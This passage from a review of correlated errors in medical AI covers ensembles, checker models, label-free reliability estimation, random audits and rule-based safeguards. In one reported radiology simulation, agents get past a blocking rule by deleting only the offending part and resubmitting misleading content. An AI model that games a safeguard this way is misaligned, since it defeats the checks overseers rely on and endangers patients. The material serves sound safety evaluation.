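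Kohli also tested whether the models were just failing on items that people found difficult. How much people disagreed about an item explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's theory, because θ measures difficulty for the models, not for people. If the same is true in medicine, clinicians cannot rely on their sense of which cases are hard when predicting where two models will fail together. However, some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings that a minority of the 100 people shared, which would exaggerate the overlap in real mistakes.

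### Clinical cases that several models fail

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 32 cases from real patients. Most were orthopaedic and came with X-rays or scans. A surgeon graded each answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The best systems passed only 8 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty about any case it failed.

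These failures would be less common in a hospital, because the team chose only cases containing something that experts expected to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, such as an easily missed finding or a history that conflicts with the image. Given these low pass rates, all seven systems would have failed about six of the 32 cases even if their errors were independent. Six patients also appear twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without, and one of them accounts for two of the 11 shared failures.

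On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. But the team had based several of the wrong options on answers that AI systems gave when they were shown no options, which probably made those options more attractive to other systems.

The systems' errors still overlapped somewhat. Two systems gave the same result, both passing or both failing, in 74.4% of comparisons on average, compared with the 66.8% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.23. When one system failed a case, another passed it only about one time in six. Choosing only hard cases may have lowered the correlation, because it removed easy cases that all the systems would have passed.

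*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The team collected 2,756 cases from online medical forums where verified doctors had answered the questions, and scored models on how well they covered the doctors' advice. They then listed the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models and compared the lists. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of cases on both divided by the number on either, was 0.24. Yan and colleagues call this low and conclude that the models have different weaknesses.

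An overlap of 0.24 means that two models' lists of their 100 worst cases have about 39 cases in common. Two random lists of 100 drawn from the 2,756 cases would share about four, so the models shared about ten times as many as expected by chance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, higher than the figure for ClinEdge. Some of the shared cases could come from the scoring, since a flawed list of expected advice would lower every model's score on the same case. Yan and colleagues are right that the models' weaknesses differ, because about 61 of one model's worst 100 cases were not among another's. But the best model earned only 39% of the available points overall, so the other model may have answered many of those 61 badly too.

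### NOHARM: does a second model make medical advice safer?

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a second model can correct the first one's mistakes, which measuring overlap does not show. Its benchmark, NOHARM, contains 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. The team listed 4,249 actions that a model might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale. A model could risk harm by recommending a bad action (an error of commission) or by leaving out a necessary one (an error of omission). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it that way.

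The first version of the study covered 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in about 22%. In the 2026 update, the rates range from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions, which checkers often miss, made up 77% of the severe errors in the first version. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, which is worse than following any of the models.

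These rates describe what could happen if someone followed a plan exactly, and they do not count injured patients. Another AI model graded the plans and often marked an action as missing if the plan only implied it. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

In the first version, Wu and colleagues had one model write a plan and one or two others revise it to reduce harm. They compared the five best arrangements of each size. Groups of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than single models, and groups with models from different companies did better than three copies of the same model. The 8.0-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the team tried many more groups than single models, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

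The updated version tests strong models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three arrangements:

- In *self-review*, a model revises its own plan.
- In a *chain*, a second model revises the first model's plan.
- In an *ensemble*, several models write plans separately and one model combines them.

The improvement from adding models depended on having a strong final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than a good model working alone. A weak final reviewer can remove good advice as easily as it removes mistakes. When Wu and colleagues kept the final reviewer and the number of models the same, reviewing another company's model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points. The choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference.

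Wu and colleagues take the 2.6-point gain as a sign that models from different companies make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch. This is plausible, and the matched comparison is fairer than the earlier one. However, the test did not measure how often two models made the same error, and part of the gain could come from some reviewers starting with a better draft than they would have written themselves. The reviewers also rewrote the plans instead of flagging them for a clinician, so the results do not give a catch rate.

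### How a checker can help when its errors are correlated

Pairs of systems with the same error correlation can have very different catch rates. The two anti-missile programs that failed together 325 times had an error correlation of about 0.22, nearly the same as the average in ClinEdge. But the Irvine program was right in 1,972 of the 2,297 tests that the Virginia program failed, so as a checker it would have caught at least 86% of those failures. In ClinEdge, a second system was right in only about 16% of the cases that the first one failed.

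The difference comes mainly from the error rates. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in a thousand, so even when its failures became 150 times as likely, it was usually right. The ClinEdge systems failed about four cases in five, so a second system would usually have been wrong even if the systems' errors had been independent. This also helps explain why the strength of the final reviewer mattered so much in NOHARM.

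A correlation between two models' errors measured on one group of cases may not apply to another. If a hospital uses a checker on all its scans, most will be easy and both models will get them right. If it uses the checker only on scans that the primary model finds uncertain, both models may do much worse, and the correlation may be quite different.

### What makes two models fail together

Two medical models can share the causes of their errors even if their developers have never met.

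| Shared cause | Example | What could make the checker's errors different |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from X-rays in which most collapsed lungs already had a chest drain | Training images from other hospitals, with more untreated patients |
| Labels | Both learned from radiology reports that overlooked the same kind of faint bleed | Labels based on later scans, biopsies or fresh expert readings |
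| Input pipeline | One conversion step gives both models a distorted image | Separate software that starts from the original file |
| Hard cases | The bleed is barely visible on the scan | Information from a different test |

A shared input pipeline can cause even a very accurate checker to miss faults. If SystmOne had used a second risk formula to check QRISK2 but given it data through the same faulty code mapping, both scores would have been wrong for the same patients. A shared pipeline is one of the easier causes of shared errors to remove, because a company can write a second pipeline without training another model.

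Models trained on the same labels resemble programs written from the same specification. Bishop describes how teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for the same reactor protection system. When the researchers compared the finished programs, they traced every remaining fault to something missing or ambiguous in the written requirements. Most of these faults affected only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, but two faults each appeared in two programs. Models trained on the same labels may have less room to differ than the teams did, because training pushes them all towards the same answers, including the wrong ones.

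It is harder to tell whether two models share training data, particularly for language models, because developers rarely publish everything they used. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their data differ. A hospital buying two image-reading models can at least ask each vendor which hospitals and scanners its training images came from.

Better data and separate software will not help much when the scan contains too little information. For safety-critical systems, Bishop suggests making the difference at a higher level, with a backup that does the same job by another method. A nuclear plant, for example, can stop a reaction with shutdown rods or with boron in the water. The medical equivalent would be a checker that uses other evidence, such as a blood test, a repeat scan or the patient's symptoms. It could still be wrong about a faint bleed,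 but not just because the bleed was hard to see on the first scan.

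## Measuring a checker's reliability without ground truth

Even if a hospital chooses a checker that differs from the primary model in its training data, software or evidence, it still has to find out how many of the primary model's errors the checker catches. That requires correct answers to compare against, and the hospital wanted a checker because it had few of them. A third model could check the checker, but the hospital would then have to measure the third model's reliability too.

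### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose a hospital runs two bleed detectors on 1,000 scans. The table shows their answers and two possible ground truths. To keep the example simple, every bleed that either detector reports is real.

| | Scans | Real bleeds if the models share no misses | Real bleeds if they share 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report a bleed | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Only the primary model reports one | 5 | 5 | 5 |
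| Only the checker reports one | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither reports one | 895 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 205 |

The models agree on 99% of the scans whether they share no misses or 100. If they share none, each finds 95% of the bleeds, and the checker catches all five that the primary model missed. If they share 100, each finds 49%, and the checker catches only 5 of the primary model's 105 misses. Running the models on a million scans would measure their agreement rate more precisely, but it still wouldn't show which case is true.

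A hospital might know from experience that about one scan in ten shows a bleed, which would make 205 bleeds hard to believe. Ten shared misses would be harder to rule out, because they would raise the total only from 105 bleeds to 115, yet the checker would then catch only a third of the primary model's misses.

Gun's *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) found this problem in a real system outside medicine. Four language models searched 15,600 US company reports for numerical limits set by lenders, such as a maximum debt ratio. Gun then changed one rule that all four shared, so that limits stated in attached loan contracts also counted. The share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The rate at which any two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points, so someone watching only the disagreements would hardly have noticed the change.

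Gun also had other language models read 220 of the reports in which all four models had found nothing. Sixteen of these reports did state a limit, which after weighting is about 5% of all such reports. All 16 misses came from rules shared by the four models, such as the software that chose which passages they read. The true figure could be higher, because the second group of models may also have missed some limits.

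### The Hui–Walter method

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before AI, because many diseases have no perfect test. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) proposed giving two imperfect tests to people in two populations with different rates of the disease.

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. In each population, the two tests sort people into four groups. Because the total is known, only three of the four counts are independent, so two populations give six independent counts. One population would give three counts for five unknowns. The second adds three counts but only one unknown, provided that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.

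Each count gives an equation. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* states the one for the share of population i that tests positive twice:

P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × pᵢ + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − pᵢ)

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and pᵢ is the prevalence. The first term covers sick people whom both tests find, and the second covers healthy people who get two false alarms. Multiplying Se₁ by Se₂ is correct only if the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition. If one test misses a sick person, the second test must be no more likely to miss that person than to miss any other sick person.

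The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped. Statisticians rule it out by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
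| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

From these counts alone, they estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%, and that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were close to those among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, where Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

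Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, so the close match is somewhat surprising. Two AI models that read the same scan are also much more alike than an X-ray and a blood test.

### What happens when the errors are shared

The method overestimates sensitivity when the two bleed detectors miss many of the same bleeds. The checker found 95 of the 100 bleeds that the primary model found. If their errors were independent, it would also have found about 95% of the bleeds that the primary model missed. It found five of those, which gives an estimate of about 5.3 bleeds missed by the primary model, including about 0.3 missed by both. Each model's estimated sensitivity is therefore 95%, but if both models actually missed 100 of the same bleeds, the true figure is 49%.

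A second population does not help. Suppose another department has half the prevalence, and the models again share about half of all misses there. In 2,000 scans, both models report a bleed on 95, each model alone reports one on 5, and neither reports one on 1,895. The Hui–Walter method again estimates each sensitivity at 95%. It fits all six counts exactly because it has six unknowns, so the fit cannot show that the independence assumption is wrong.

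Shared errors therefore make both models look more accurate than they are. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* reports the same pattern for groups of observers, and adds that any observer whose errors are independent of the others' looks less accurate than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, using four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture, which works differently. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, an analysis that assumed independent errors underestimated the culture's specificity. The 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations.

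The likely reason is that the analysis treated the culture result as a false alarm when it showed an infection that all four blood tests had missed. A hospital that compared four similar language models with one different checker could make the same mistake and discard the checker it most needed.

Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*, found that the bias from correlated errors is often relatively small, but can be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms, as in population screening. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* looked for correlated errors between laboratory methods for reading a gene and found no convincing evidence of them.

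AI models give less reason for confidence. On the one medical test set Rao and Callison-Burch used, language models repeated 56% of the errors made by one "decision model". If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 28%.

Even when the assumption holds, measuring reliability without labels takes far more samples. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a planned study of a cattle tuberculosis test would need about 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points. If the animals were known to be infected, about 320 would be enough.

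### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a related method for patient records. It can handle many raters and questions with more than two answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists who rated patients' health and dentists who assessed teeth. The calculation goes in a loop:

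1. Guess the correct answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Three raters are enough to measure reliability without ground truth on a yes-or-no question in a single population, because their answers give seven independent counts for seven unknowns. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) prove this in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* for AI judges that do better than chance and make independent errors. They also show that two judges are generally not enough.

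If most raters share a mistake, though, the first guess is wrong, so step 2 scores those raters as correct and step 3 gives them more influence. Gorbett and colleagues used the model to estimate the highest possible rate of false agreement between pairs of language models. On a set of film reviews, the real rate exceeded this estimated maximum for about two thirds of the pairs.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the errors of 32 language models on three sets of language questions to calculate that the models' votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Kohli found roughly the same with nine models.

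### Anchored panels of judges

Another approach compares a panel of AI judges with an outside reference, or *anchor*, such as a set of human scores. This can reveal errors that the judges share, but only if the anchor does not contain the same errors. Radiology reports would be a poor anchor for bleed detectors if radiologists missed the same faint bleeds as the detectors.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far an anchor shares the judges' errors. The method treats each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and that judge's own error. It treats each anchor's score as the sum of the true quality, an unknown amount of the common error, and the anchor's own error. With at least two judges and two anchors, the method can calculate that unknown amount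 from how their scores vary together.

If this description is right, every pair of judges should vary together to the same degree, and a pre-test checks whether they do. Sunkavalli applied the pre-test to two real panels, and both failed it. One was a panel of three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other was a panel of six language models from different providers that had marked 499 answers to maths and science questions. The language models' unevenness on the pre-test was 0.175, above the limit of 0.064.

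Sunkavalli then ran the calculation on the language models anyway, using three artificial anchors built to correlate at 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. The estimated correlations were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The pre-test gave a useful warning before anyone relied on those numbers, but passing it would not prove that an anchor is sound. If the judges and anchors all share a bias to the same degree, the method counts that bias as true quality. This could easily happen in radiology, where old reports often supply both the training labels and the reference.

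### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing any correct answers and without assuming independence. It uses pairs of complementary claims, exactly one of which is true. A clinical pair could be:

- "This scan shows a bleed inside the skull."
- "This scan shows no bleed inside the skull."

A tester puts the two contradictory claims in each pair to each model separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the tester knows this without reading the scan. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs for which this happens is the *consistency floor*. The true rate of false agreement, meaning the share of false claims that both models accept, cannot be lower than this floor.

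Suppose the scan shows a faint bleed that both models miss. Each rejects the first claim and accepts the second. Their answers are consistent and look the same as two correct readings of a healthy scan. Gorbett and colleagues call this a "shared flip" and prove that unlabelled answers are not enough to determine how often it happens. Swapping which claim in each pair is true would turn correct answers into shared flips without changing any model's answer.

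In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, each with a true and a false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. The other four errors go undetected, and in medicine they would be the silent failures a hospital most wants to find.

The claims also need careful wording. "The bleed has grown" and "the bleed has shrunk" would not work as a pair, because both are false if the bleed has stayed the same size. The method is better suited to language models. It does not suit a detector that gives each scan a single score, because such a detector can never answer both "bleed" and "no bleed".

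### Results from 15 language models

The team tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. The sets, none of them medical, included simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. Four of the five could supply complementary pairs. The tests covered 498 combinations of two models and a set of claims.

After the researchers corrected for many models' tendency to say yes to almost anything, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the set. Without the correction, it accounted for 71% to 98%, because those models often accepted both claims. Of the claims that a typical pair of models agreed were true, 8% to 37% were false on three of the sets. Using the floor, the researchers could prove only 2% to 11% false.

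The team also tested whether information from inside the models would help. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim) to tell true claims from false ones. Two models might reach the same wrong answer in different ways, and their probes could then disagree.

With one type of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The table splits each figure into the two terms of the false-agreement formula.

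| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, because the probes' errors were as correlated as the models' answers. The researchers trained the probes, but not the models, on labelled claims, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The probes also contradicted themselves less often, so more of their shared errors were flips that the floor could not detect.

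Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a hospital would learn far more by measuring its own pair than by asking which companies made the models.

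The floor does not show which of the agreed answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector that used both models' activations to rank agreed claims by how likely they were to be shared errors. Its AUC averaged 0.82 on new claims from a set it had trained on, but about 0.65 on sets it had not seen, where it did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests.

A simpler method, which ranked claims from lowest to highest probe confidence, needed no examples of shared errors and had an AUC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. A hospital that bought a detector trained on another hospital's cases would need labelled cases of its own to find out whether the detector was better than this ranking.

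### Auditing a random sample of agreements

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, which measures shared errors directly. In the example with 1,000 scans, any shared misses must be among the 895 scans that neither model flagged. If 100 of those show a bleed, an expert who reads 30 of them at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. This review can distinguish between two explanations that a million unlabelled scans could not, and it takes two and a half hours at five minutes a scan.

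Measuring the catch rate takes a larger sample. Suppose a hospital runs both models on 10,000 scans. Reviewers of the disagreements confirm 100 bleeds that only the checker found, and both models clear another 8,900 scans. The share of the primary model's missed bleeds that the checker catches is then

catch rate = 100 ÷ (100 + shared misses)

The table shows what the hospital could conclude, with 95% confidence, after experts re-read some of the 8,900. The rows where the experts found no bleeds use the rule of three.

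| Scans re-read | Bleeds found | Shared misses among the 8,900 | Catch rate | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Fewer than 89 | Above 53% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 3 | 18 to 257 | 28% to 84% | 25 hours |
| 2,400 | 0 | About 11 or fewer | At least 90% | 200 hours |
| 2,400 | 24 | 57 to 132 | 43% to 64% | 200 hours |

A small sample is good at exposing a bad checker but cannot prove that a checker is excellent. If experts read 300 scans and find no bleeds, that shows only that the checker catches more than about half of the missed bleeds. To support a claim that it catches 90%, they would have to read 2,400 scans without finding one.

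Unlike the methods without labels, an audit does not depend on how the models fail. In simulations, Ameur and colleagues used both approaches to estimate how often an AI system succeeded at its tasks. As the errors of three judges became more dependent on one another, the average error of an estimate without labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that used human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed within about 1 point. Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits as the default for anyone who can pay for human labels.

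The sample has to come from the same kind of cases the checker will handle. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which one AI judge recognised 84% of successes on the shortest tasks but only 18% on the longest. A hospital that audited mostly simple scans could overestimate its checker's reliability.

Staff should also fix the sample size in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Otherwise they may stop as soon as the result looks good. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every simulated case, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of runs.

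As when they review disagreements, the experts should judge each scan before seeing either model's answer. They can still miss a bleed that is too faint for both people and the models to detect. For some of the sample, the hospital could use a later scan or the patient's outcome, which takes longer but does not rely on anyone having seen the bleed the first time.

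## What changes when the checker can be understood

Auditing cases where an opaque checker agrees with the primary model can measure how often the checker misses errors, but the sample size limits how low a rate the audit can establish. By the rule of three, showing that a checker passes a dangerous prescription less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without a miss. Butler and Finelli's argument that testing takes too long applies to testers who cannot use the software's internal structure. If a checker is simple enough to read in full, people can look for its faults directly instead of waiting for them to cause errors. They can't do this with an opaque checker, even if its errors are unrelated to the primary model's.

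### The possibly perfect checker

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a simple checker can add. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system was meant to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the plant needed it. It had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim it had no faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have had no design faults.

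Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect backup would never fail in the way that matters. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random case, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one case.

1. The whole system fails only if the main system and the backup fail on the same case.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so this can happen only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
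3. Imperfection is a property of the backup as a whole, so it does not vary from case to case. If the main system fails, the case was probably a hard one, but that does not change the probability that the backup contains a fault.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The result is an upper limit because it assumes an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Most real faults would affect far fewer cases.

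The same multiplication does not work for two opaque models. An opaque bleed detector certainly misses some bleeds, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the formula gives no improvement over p_A. To get a lower figure, a hospital would have to use the detector's failure rate instead. The calculation would then need Littlewood and Miller's covariance term, which is difficult to measure, because the two detectors may tend to fail on the same scans.

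### A dose limit on a model's prescriptions

Suppose a model drafts prescriptions, and a rule blocks any that would give an adult more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day, the usual maximum. The rule multiplies the dose by the number of doses a day and compares the result with 4,000. The model exceeds the limit in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions. Reviewers read the code, test every dose and frequency that the software accepts, and judge that there is a 1% probability that the rule still has a fault. The probability that an excessive dose gets through is then at most

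0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 10 in every million prescriptions. This figure is an average of two very different possibilities. There is a 99% probability that the rule stops all 1,000 excessive doses in a million prescriptions, and a 1% probability that it misses some or all of them.

An opaque checker that errs on 1% of prescriptions would miss about 324 of the 1,000 excessive doses if its errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with the model's, though it may sound just as good.

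The rule and the model can still fail together if both receive the same wrong information. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a failure with a shared cause:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. A hospital's C could easily be larger. Suppose that 1 prescription in 10,000 exceeds the limit because the patient already takes another product containing paracetamol that is missing from the record. Neither the model nor the rule can detect this, so 100 excessive doses per million get through, ten times as many as from faults in the rule. Reading the rule would not reveal the problem, just as reading QRISK2's formula did not reveal the faulty code mapping.

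The 1% also needs evidence, because experts can overlook faults even in published proofs. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* describes a method for calculating delays on a network that many cars use. Researchers published a proof of the method in 1994, and engineers relied on it for systems in at least 20 million cars before anyone found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood say the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines. They still think a probability of imperfection below 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for simple software with thorough analysis and testing.

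### What a rule cannot cover

A rule can work as designed and still do harm if it checks the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. Software on the plane treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the software triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument screens while the pilots were trying to recover.

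A fixed dose limit can also be wrong for a particular patient. *MedGuardBench* (2026) points out that 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has poor kidney function or takes the blood thinner warfarin. A rule that considers only the drug and the dose has to either allow or block that prescription for everyone. Developers can add the patient's conditions and other drugs, but each addition makes the rule harder to check and relies on another entry in the patient's record being correct. For some tasks, such as recognising a bleed on a scan, nobody can write a rule.

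Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured how much rules can achieve on paperwork. In a simulated radiology department, six AI agents, which are language models that can use other software, recorded findings, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. Eleven rules checked each entry before the system saved it, for example by confirming that its cited source existed and was current. In a third arrangement, a language model also reviewed every entry that passed the rules.

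| Safeguards | Tasks with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Rules added | 16.7% | 36% |
| Rules and a language-model checker added | 13.2% | 32% |

The rules alone may have had no effect, because the 95% interval for the change in serious errors ran from a 6.1-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. A rule could confirm that an outside letter was current and belonged to the right patient, but not that it named the correct side for a collapsed lung. In tasks with misleading documents, most of the agents' serious wrong statements cited the misleading document as their source. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of these tasks still ended in a serious error.

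A serious error remained in 24% of the tasks where a safeguard correctly blocked an entry. In some of these, the agent had deleted only the part that broke the rule and resubmitted the misleading content. Replacing the language-model checker with a stronger one did not reduce errors in the two agents tested. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors looked well supported by the documents, which would make them hard for any checker to spot.

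### Rules that depend on an opaque model

Some developers try to extend rules to harder tasks by using a language model to collect the facts. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for mental-health chatbots in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. Two trainee clinical psychologists decided on four rules, including one that requires the reply to give a crisis line when a user may be in danger. The team proved seven properties of the rules and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of the 16 facts the rules use. But a language model supplies 15 of those facts, including how distressed the user is, and the proofs do not show that its answers are right.

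The team compared this checker with the same language model acting as a judge, which read the rules and gave its own verdict. The judge was more accurate on the one check the team could score against clinicians' labels, which looked for missing crisis lines. It raised false alarms in 28% of 81 conversations, compared with 48% for the rule-based checker. Each missed 2 of 13 real violations.

The rule-based checker had the advantage that developers could trace its mistakes. After the team revised the rules and the questions used to collect facts, the checker blocked 16% of replies in a set of 500 borderline conversations, up from 6%. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so the team knew the reworded questions had caused most of the increase. A developer could then fix the questions without changing the rules.

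The judge's mistakes were harder to explain. It marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis line as needing to add one, yet when the team asked the same model whether the line was there, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how the model works. When the judge also wrote out its reasons, it marked 54 replies as needing to add a crisis line, contradicting its own factual answers on 52 of them.

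### Readable models and added explanations

A readable primary model makes faults easier to trace, just as a readable checker does. A doctor who sees that QRISK2 has counted a patient as a smoker can correct the entry if the patient has never smoked. The explanation for the score is the calculation itself, so it can't misdescribe what the model did. This is the main argument for *interpretable* models, which developers design so that people can follow them. They are most practical when the inputs are a few meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure. A scan contains millions of pixels that mean little individually, so a formula based on them would be hard to follow even if every term were visible.

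Developers of opaque models often add an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map of the parts of a scan that most influenced the answer or a written account of why the diagnosis fits. The objection is that this explanation is a separate, simplified description of the model. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong or incomplete in some cases, and the clinician does not know which.

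Even an accurate explanation may not reveal a mistake. Suppose a bleed detector mistakes a thickened membrane for blood, as RAPID ICH apparently did. A heat map centred on the membrane would show which area triggered the detection, but a radiologist would still have to decide whether the bright area was blood.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

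### Experiments on explanations

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did little to offset biased AI advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with explanations and 11.3 without them.

Other results are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But some of those improvements, such as a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in a neurosurgical study, seem to reflect the combined effect of the AI's answers and its explanations, so the answers alone might have produced much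 of the gain.

A stronger test needs a group that sees the AI's answer without the explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues included one in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

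Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. But part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its reasoning step by step and in 15 when it did not. That difference could account for up to 5 points. Another format, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, did not significantly improve accuracy and, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, raised the risk that radiologists would follow wrong advice.

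People whom explanations help most may also be the easiest to mislead. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong answers, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

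### Judging opaque tools by their results

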